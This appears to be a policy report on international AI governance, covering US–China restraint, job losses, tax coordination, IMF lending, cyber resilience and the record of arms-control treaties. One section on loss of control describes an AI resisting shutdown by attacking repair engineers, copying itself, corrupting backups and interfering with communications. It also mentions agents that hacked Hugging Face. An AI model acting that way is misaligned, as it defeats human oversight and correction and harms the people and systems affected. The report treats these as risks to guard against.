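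China has endorsed human control of AI but has not accepted any limit on frontier training. Because it is slightly behind, it could gain from a cap that stopped the leader, but it would lose from one that froze the leader's advantage in chips. After the September summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a means of competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

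According to ABC News, Amodei and Altman had both slowed their companies' development that month, although Amodei warned that Chinese companies could pull ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that if the follower keeps racing, some measures that make the leader safer increase the danger for the world. A monthly ceiling on risk has this effect because it slows the leader mostly at the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids this.

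Both governments were meanwhile extending their controls on technology. The United States restricts chips, and China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after talks with Washington. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The draft exempted technology that was already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

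Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, has become a separate dispute. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

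If distillation is the main reason that Chinese models are so close to American ones, Washington may hope to restore its lead by blocking it, and will see less need to negotiate. If distillation is one of several reasons, the American lead is short whatever Washington does, and Washington has more reason to make a deal. An agreement could include a truce in which China polices distillation and the United States relaxes some chip controls, with inspectors at the sites that receive the chips. Unlike most proposals for limits, this would give each side something it already wants.

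### Agreements without one or both powers

An American-led coalition without China would cover the most capable developers and nearly all the makers of advanced chips, but it could hold back development only for about as long as its lead lasted. With a six-month lead, members could spend up to six months on safety before China caught up, and less if the pause also gave Chinese developers time to copy released models. A coalition of China and others without the United States would not bind the strongest developers, and few Chinese leaders would choose to fall further behind them.

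If the United States and China both stayed out, the remaining countries would have few frontier developers to restrain, and their influence would come from trade. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in principle slow both powers by withholding chips and the equipment to make them. But all four rely on the United States for protection, the Dutch through NATO and the others against China or North Korea. ASML's chipmaking machines also contain American parts, which gives the United States some legal control over them. Even a complete embargo would leave about 20 million frontier chips running.

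The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and others could more realistically refuse models that fail common safety tests. A company would probably accept a test costing a few million dollars in order to keep customers on several continents, but it would not give up a research programme it expected to lead to superintelligence.

Smaller powers can also agree not to become havens for training runs that are banned elsewhere. *The Closing Window* argues that restraint could be built around the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, but that this gets harder as frontier development spreads to more countries. If it does spread, the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building very large data centres, could matter a great deal. Such countries would give up little by promising now to admit inspectors and to refuse training runs that a later US–China agreement would forbid, since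 nobody has yet offered them much money to break the promise.

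## Cushioning economic and infrastructure shocks across borders

Governments that cannot persuade the United States or China to limit AI development can still reduce how far a shock spreads. Unemployment insurance, emergency loans, spare equipment and repair crews are useful whether AI progress speeds up or stalls, and governments can fund most of them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. International help matters because shocks spread through trade, banks and shared software, and the countries hit hardest may be the poorest.

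### The missing office jobs

The best-known evidence of an economic shock is a November 2026 estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. The estimate came from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a worker-training non-profit. About two dozen companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

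*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) compares the actual number of white-collar jobs, 31.9 million, with the roughly 33.4 million there would be if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. The gap is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Lowering the annual rate after 2019 by just 0.2 percentage points would remove almost a third of it. More reliable evidence is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

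The researchers think most of the missing workers were never hired, which would explain why there has been no wave of layoffs. They caution that AI may not be the whole cause, because interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level job postings were 3% to 8% below their 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but they hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This difference suggests that AI played a part, but it is not conclusive, because technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI and also hired unusually many people in 2021.

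Some evidence points the other way. Fortune (2026) reported on a PwC study in which companies that use AI heavily were adding staff faster than those least exposed to it, although the share of entry-level jobs seemed to be shrinking. But a company that uses AI well may grow by taking customers from competitors, which then hire fewer people.

So far this is a fairly small disruption, since 1.5 million jobs are about 1% of American employment. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may need to change occupation over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. But only about one worker in seven could switch with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

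Most remedies are domestic. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted measures over sweeping ones because the effects will be uneven, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the scale of dislocation is no reason to wait. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, would use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, teaching and public services instead of relying on cash payments. This would preserve workers' bargaining power as well as their income, but it requires a government that can collect the revenue.

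### From lost wages to a financial crisis

Suppose each missing job would have paid $80,000 a year and the government would have taken 30% in income and payroll taxes. The 1.5 million missing jobs then cost the government $36 billion a year, about 2% of a federal deficit of $1.8 trillion. If ten times as many jobs disappeared, the government would lose $360 billion a year. Supporting each of those people with $25,000 a year would cost another $375 billion, and together the two would raise the deficit by about 40%.

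The speed of job losses matters more than the total. Losing 15 million American jobs, which is near the top of McKinsey's range, would mean losing 1.5 million a year if it took ten years, and American employers normally hire about 5 million people a month. If it took two years or less, it would be much worse than the loss of nearly 9 million jobs after the 2008 financial crisis.

Banks could spread the damage to people whose jobs were safe. A bank that has lent $100 might have $10 of its owners' money to absorb losses. If 10% of borrowers stop paying and the bank recovers 60% of what they owe, it loses $4. If 25% stop paying, it loses all $10 and fails. Well before that, it would cut its lending, and sound companies that could no longer borrow would lay off staff too.

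The damage to banks depends largely on who loses their jobs. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70% of the decline to be among the lower-paid two-fifths of workers, who tend to have smaller mortgages or none. If AI instead displaced programmers, lawyers and accountants, it would hit the borrowers that banks consider safest. Past default rates would be a poor guide to future ones, because these workers have never lost their incomes in such large numbers at once.

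For this to become a crisis, displaced workers would have to go without comparable pay for longer than their savings lasted. Governments would also have to fail to tax whatever replaced the wages. When a company replaces staff with AI, the money it saves becomes higher profits or lower prices, and may end up where the government taxes lightly or cannot tax. And investors would have to doubt that the government could repay its debts, because otherwise it could borrow until the economy adjusted.

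The second condition is easiest to meet in countries without frontier developers. Suppose an insurer in such a country replaces clerks paid €4 million a year with an American AI service costing €1 million. If the state had been collecting 35% of those wages, it loses €1.4 million a year. The insurer's profit rises by €3 million, which brings in €0.6 million if profits are taxed at 20%. The state is therefore €0.8 million a year worse off, before it pays any unemployment benefits.

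A shock could also come if AI disappoints investors. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in October 2025 that a stock market crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Financial safeguards therefore have to work both if AI replaces many workers and if it earns much less than investors expect.

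### Taxing AI profits in several countries at once

If one country alone taxes AI profits heavily, companies may move those profits elsewhere on paper. A coordinated tax removes the reason to move them. *The First-Rung Problem* (2026) goes further and proposes an "AI Transition Tax" to pay for a Global AI Workforce Compact.

Economists are mostly skeptical of a tax on AI alone. An IMF staff paper, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), advised against special AI taxes because they could slow productivity growth. It recommended better taxation of capital income and stronger unemployment insurance instead. A special tax would also require officials to decide how much of a company's profit came from AI, which is nearly impossible once most software contains AI.

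In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI displaces labour, taxes on consumption could become a main source of revenue. One practical advantage is that more than 100 countries already charge value-added tax or a similar tax on digital services from abroad. But most businesses can reclaim the tax on what they buy, so the state collects it only when their customers spend money. Insurers usually cannot, because many countries, including EU members, exempt insurance from the tax. At a 20% rate, the insurer in the example would pay €0.2 million in tax on its AI subscription, covering only part of the state's €0.8 million loss.

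The closest thing to a coordinated tax on AI profits is the 15% minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021 through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It applies to multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Ignoring deductions for staff and buildings, if such a company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing 10%, or $100 million. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if the home country also declines, other countries where the company operates can. The scheme spread because a tax haven that stays out no longer attracts companies by doing so and loses the revenue to other countries.

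By 2025, dozens of countries had written the minimum tax into their own laws from a common template, so they did not need a treaty. This worked well against small tax havens but poorly against the United States. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force there, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from top-up taxes collected by their home country or by third countries, on the grounds that they already faced American minimum taxes. The wider group accepted this in January 2026. Countries can still collect a top-up on profits that those companies report locally, but the strongest means of enforcement no longer applies to Google, or to OpenAI or Anthropic if they become profitable enough to owe the tax.

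A second part of the 2021 deal would have done more for countries like the one in the insurance example. It would have let them tax part of the largest multinationals' profits because customers live there, even if the companies report no profit there. This would have changed existing tax treaties, so it required a new treaty. Negotiators published the text in 2023, but the treaty could not enter into force without the United States and has never taken effect. Meanwhile, some countries had introduced their own taxes on digital companies' revenue. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

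An AI tax would probably meet the same resistance, because even more of the profits belong to American companies. There may also be little profit to tax for years, because developers spend most of what they earn on chips and data centres. Workers could lose their jobs well before the tax raised any money to help them.

### Promises to share a windfall

Companies could promise to share exceptional profits before anyone knows which of them will make any. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed a binding contract of this kind. In its illustrative schedule, a company would give away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

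With world output at $120 trillion, a company earning 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $250 billion a year under the clause, about $30 for every person alive. The most profitable company of 2025 would have owed less than $1 billion. The clause therefore insures against an extreme outcome and would do little for office workers in an ordinary downturn.

A contract to share a windfall across borders needs no treaty, but it depends on courts to enforce it. A government that wanted the windfall for its own citizens could tax it first or forbid the transfer. A treaty would bind governments more firmly to share, but the United States would have to agree to send abroad money that its own displaced workers would want.

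### Loans from the IMF

The International Monetary Fund already lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Its members have made roughly $1 trillion available for it to lend, and it can pay out emergency loans within weeks. During the pandemic it lent to about 90 countries. In August 2021 it also created $650 billion of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for dollars or euros. Creating special drawing rights requires 85% of the votes, so the United States, which holds about 16.5%, can veto it.

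AI could widen the gap between the countries that contribute to the IMF and those that borrow from it. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper, estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Countries that export office work are at particular risk. The Philippines earns nearly $40 billion a year from call centres and similar services, which employ about 1.8 million people.

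If AI took half of that business, the country would lose almost $20 billion of foreign income a year. Under the IMF's normal limits in 2025, it could have borrowed about $17 billion in total. It also has reserves of more than $100 billion, so it would have several years to adjust, but poorer countries would have less time.

IMF loans suit a temporary shortfall, caused for example by a bad harvest or a panic among investors. A country that had permanently lost its main export industry would still lack that income after borrowing, and would also have a debt to repay. The IMF also tends to ask borrowers to reduce their deficits, which could mean cutting unemployment support just as more people need it. Its Resilience and Sustainability Trust, created in 2022 for climate change and pandemic preparedness, offers a better model because its loans last 20 years, with no principal due for the first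 ten and a half. The IMF's board could create a similar trust for AI without a new treaty, but richer members would have to provide the money.

### Watching the financial system

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the banking crisis, looks for dangers that national regulators might miss. In a 2024 report, it warned that AI could make banks and funds trade in similar ways, expose them to cyberattacks and leave them dependent on a few suppliers. Its October 2025 report found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial companies use AI, and lacked data and common definitions.

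A national regulator can find out which model its own banks use to detect fraud, but it may not know if, for example, 20 of the world's 29 most important banks use the same one. If that model failed, or an attacker learned how to deceive it, all 20 would be in trouble on the same day. The Financial Stability Board could collect the figures and publish how many banks rely on the same model, without naming them. It cannot order a bank to change suppliers, because its recommendations are not binding.

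The EU has gone further in its own law. Since January 2025, European supervisors have been able to inspect the technology companies that its financial sector depends on. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies for this oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Extending such checks to the main suppliers of AI models would not require a treaty either.

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Would it need a treaty? |
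|---|---|---|
| 15% minimum tax | In force in dozens of countries, with an exemption for American multinationals | No |
| Taxing foreign AI companies' profits where their customers live | Draft convention from 2023, not in force | Yes, in most cases |
| Windfall sharing by companies | Only proposed | No, a contract is enough |
| Windfall sharing by governments | Only proposed | Yes, to be binding |
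| IMF loans | Available, but none designed for AI | No, but new money needs members' consent |
| Financial Stability Board monitoring | Under way, at an early stage | No |

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Money cannot help people much if the systems that deliver it stop working. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search software for flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

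Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 exploited a year earlier. Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that VulnCheck had examined a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% therefore had a confirmed fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a fix protects users only once they install it.

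The supermarket freezer attacks of autumn 2026 show how slowly protection can spread. In October, hackers got into internet-connected refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops. France's cybersecurity agency knew at the time that the attackers were targeting several brands. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that freezers warmed up three weeks later in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. No agency had identified the attackers, and there was no public evidence that they used AI.

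Governments already share some tools for dealing with software flaws. Most of the world identifies these flaws by numbers from a single catalogue, which the American government funds. The funding nearly lapsed in April 2025, and the EU opened its own database the following month. Since September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. Other countries could copy that rule without a treaty. A small fund to pay software maintainers for urgent repairs would benefit every country that uses their software.

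### The attack on Britain's benefits system

Late on 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected intruders in its systems. The department said in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that it had taken several online services offline as a precaution but was still paying pensions and benefits. This left 8.4 million people unable to reach their Universal Credit accounts, while about 2.5 million payments a day continued, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that accounts were back by 3 December, though access was patchy.

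AI's role in the attack is less certain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government was confirming AI's involvement. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government has not said which agency made the assessment.

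The attack stayed a disruption rather than becoming a catastrophe mainly because the department could close its websites without stopping payments. If payments had depended on the same systems, every further day offline would have left another 2.5 million people without money for rent or food. Some claimants still reported late or missing payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), and the department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines. At 50 calls a day each, they would need 280 days to speak to every Universal Credit claimant once.

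Flexible rules can also reduce the harm an outage causes. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* explained how people could backdate new claims and avoid sanctions for appointments or reports they couldn't manage online. Such changes take little effort if officials prepare them in advance.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not exploit new kinds of weakness, so ordinary precautions would stop many of them. Its head, Richard Horne, expects AI to find and exploit flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). But the government had admitted in January 2026 that it could not meet its target of protecting all its organisations from known flaws by 2030. The Prime Minister's Office has since pointed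 to £500 million of new money for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

### Mutual aid and backup systems

Countries can share experts and equipment that each would rarely need. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance in any month of an attack that takes 100 specialists to repair. If each kept its own team, they would need 1,000 specialists in total. A shared team of 300 would be too small only if four or more countries needed it in the same month, which would happen in about 1.3% of months if the attacks were independent.

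If one flaw hit all ten countries at once, the team could send each of them only 30 people. Mutual aid works best against separate attacks, and AI could make simultaneous ones more common, either because attackers use it to strike many targets quickly or because many organisations rely on the same faulty model. The partners should therefore decide in advance who gets help first. They should also include countries that use different suppliers, since their systems are less likely to fail at the same time.

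The EU has had a small version of such a team since 2025. Its Cybersecurity Reserve, with a budget of €36 million over three years, pays private companies to be ready to help member states and some partner countries after a serious attack. There is no worldwide equivalent, so poorer countries depend on offers of help from friendly governments. When a criminal gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems in 2022, the country declared a national emergency, and the United States later gave it $25 million to rebuild its cyber defences.

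Equipment is harder to share than people. A large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive, and one built for a particular grid may not fit another. Neighbouring countries could agree on common designs and keep a shared stock of spares. Many governments blocked exports of masks in 2020, and neighbours could agree not to do the same with spare parts in an emergency.

The safest backup for a service that runs on AI is one that does not use the same model. A hospital could keep a second supplier, older software, or staff who can do the work by hand. Keeping staff reduces the savings that companies buy AI for, and a company that has already cut its clerks has no one to take over. Regulators could require essential services to show once a year that they can run for 72 hours without any AI model. This would make automation somewhat more expensive, but warning lines between governments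 are of little use to a hospital that cannot switch off its AI.

### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think governments and researchers have neglected measures like these. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a non-profit to work on them. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

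Kapoor and colleagues want to reform existing institutions, a position they place between those of two other groups. One group expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. The other wants to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient.

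They want a broad range of safety defences, with resilience at the centre and alignment as only one part. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, efforts to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands will eventually fail, and a society that has prepared for attacks will be better off than one that has relied on preventing them. The argument is persuasive for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

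Governments that dislike regulation may also be more willing to support resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. A government that wants to win an AI race can accept that reasoning, because a country that has to shut down its power grid after every attack will fall behind.

Important organisations adopt AI slowly, which delays some dangers and is part of the basis for believing that institutions will have time to adapt, but it also delays defences against other dangers. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Attackers, however, don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate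 a tool that fails nine times out of ten. They can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to install the security updates that would protect it.

### Why resilience might not contain a loss of control

People who fear a loss of control reply that resilience depends on people being able to repair the damage. Unlike a storm, an AI system that was resisting shutdown might attack the engineers restoring the power. It could copy itself to new computers, corrupt the backups or interfere with the messages that repair crews rely on. If the loss of control were permanent, recovery would be impossible, however resilient the infrastructure.

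The reply is strongest for a system far more capable than the people trying to stop it. Resilience can help a good deal against weaker systems. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited lapses in basic security, and the precautions that keep out criminals would also limit what an escaped agent could reach. Good security could stop a small incident from growing, though it could not guarantee control of a superintelligence.

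In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), contributors from both camps agreed on measures beyond resilience. They said governments should prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement and keep AI from autonomously controlling critical systems. They also supported independent audits and more openness from developers.

They disagree more about strict limits on development. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises the 2025 essay as arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. For example, restricting advanced models to a few companies would leave many defenders without the best tools and make those companies a single point of failure. If AI is not a normal technology, omitting those measures could be the worse mistake, because a society can relax an unnecessary limit later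 but cannot undo a permanent loss of control.

Evidence on self-improvement could narrow the disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If the agents keep failing, institutions have more time to adapt, but if they start to succeed, Britain's timetable for fixing known flaws, which already runs past 2030, will look far too slow.

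## What earlier treaties achieved

Most protection against shocks needs no treaty, but binding limits on AI training probably would need one. People who propose such limits often point to older treaties on weapons and pollution as proof that governments can give up something dangerous and keep their word. A few of those treaties worked very well, but researchers who looked at a larger number of treaties found that most achieved little.

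### The evidence from 53 treaties

The broadest evidence is a synthesis that Steven Hoffman, of York University in Canada, and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The final analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, wrongly describes the synthesis as an analysis of all 250,000.

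Treaties on trade and finance mostly achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect as groups, and a few individual treaties seemed to do harm. Child labour, for example, increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

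Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference, which seems to count against AI proposals that rely on reporting and reviews. But according to the Canadian broadcaster CTV News, only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security did. The enforcement result is therefore based on two environmental treaties and cannot show whether penalties would make an arms control treaty work better.

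Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, probably because a country loses immediately if others stop trading with it. Treaties among about five countries or fewer also did better than those among hundreds. The effects were largest around signing, smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty entered into force. These results seem to favour a quick deal between the United States and China over a worldwide convention, but the large effect at signing could also mean that governments sign when they are about to change their behaviour anyway.

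The method has limits too. To combine studies of child labour with studies of trade, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The z-score measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. If a treaty cuts smuggling by 10 percentage points and the standard error is 5, z is 2. A study with four times as much data would halve the standard error and give a z of 4 for the same treaty. The study protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, did at least set out the main comparisons in advance, between policy fields and between enforcement mechanisms.

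This kind of study is poorly suited to arms control. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war in a century would be worth more than all the others together, but its effect would hardly show up in the data. If nearly every country joins a treaty, few outsiders remain for comparison, and if the treaty protects them too, members will look no safer than non-members. A finding of "no measurable effect" is therefore weak evidence that security treaties fail, but it does suggest that supporters of a new one should explain why theirs would work.

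### From first warning to working rules

Case histories show more about how a treaty works, although people tend to choose famous cases. AI researchers mention the four below most often.

| Treaty | First clear warning | In force | Years | What it forbids | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Hiroshima, 1945 | 1970 | 25 | Nuclear weapons, except in the five countries that already had them | IAEA inspectors |
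| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chlorine gas at Ypres, 1915 | 1997 | 82 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | First ban on using germs in war, 1925 | 1975 | 50 | Making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol | A paper on damage to the ozone layer, 1974 | 1989 | 15 | Making and using ozone-depleting chemicals, in stages | Countries' own reports, plus air measurements |

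From any reasonable starting date, these treaties took decades or close to it, but most of that time passed before the main powers wanted a treaty. Serious talks on the NPT began in 1965, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, and countries signed it in 1968. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than three years after President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole. Only the chemical weapons talks took much longer, largely because governments had to agree on inspections of private industry, and an AI treaty would have the same difficulty.

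### Nuclear weapons and Iran

The NPT is a bargain in which five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the others gave up the right to build any, accepted inspections and received help with nuclear power. In the 1960s, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Only four of them ever built one, and South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has built them while under the treaty and its inspections. Only North Korea has left the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

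It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. The main problem is that countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 countries have no interest in the bomb and join, while ten want it and stay out. Any country that builds a bomb will then be outside the treaty, even if the treaty changed no country's decision.

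The best statistical evidence that a security treaty can work comes from a 2016 study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compared members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to join. They estimated the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If those chances stayed constant, about 20% of members and 75% of non-members would pursue them within 20 years. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matching can't be perfect, but the hidden differences would have to be large to reverse the result.

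The inspectors' record in Iran is less encouraging. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA investigated, and in 2006 its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and admitted more inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it.

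In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA has not had access to them since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 19 November 2026). More strikes followed in a war that began in February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. The Arms Control Association considers a response unlikely because Russia and China voted against the move and can both veto Council action (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

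By November the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran refused to discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* quotes Iran's reply).

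This history suggests that combining AI inspections with threats of sabotage is risky. The bombing badly damaged Iran's known plants, but it also left inspectors unable to monitor the nuclear material. A country that declares its data centres gives its rivals a list of targets. After one attack, it would have good reason to hide the next site, and data centres are much easier to build in secret than enrichment plants.

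### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best record of destroying existing weapons. Its members destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the OPCW's supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023. All but four countries belong to the convention.

The OPCW also visits ordinary chemical factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Almost 5,000 factories are subject to inspection, but before the pandemic the OPCW inspected about 240 a year, an average of one visit per factory every 20 years. Factories that handle the most dangerous substances are inspected more often. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of another member at about 12 hours' notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government is awkward, and finding nothing would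 embarrass the accuser. MIRI's draft AI agreement also includes challenge inspections, and governments might be just as reluctant to use them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, but it kept some weapons back, and its air force used them. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the attacks that led to the decision, and Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Members restored those rights on 9 July 2026, 19 months after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The following month, under the new government, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that Assad's government had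 not declared during more than a decade of inspections (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

Russia faced milder consequences. In 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used a Russian-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council. But Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations.

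Wasil concludes that inspectors supply valuable facts but that enforcement depends on the great powers. This is a serious problem for AI because the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most, can each veto any Security Council penalty against them.

### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no agency to look for them. Members are supposed to submit yearly reports about their laboratories, but many do not. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council. Russia became the first to do so in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine, and only China voted with it on the Council.

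The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the laboratory. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

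Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could make the same argument against inspections of their models.

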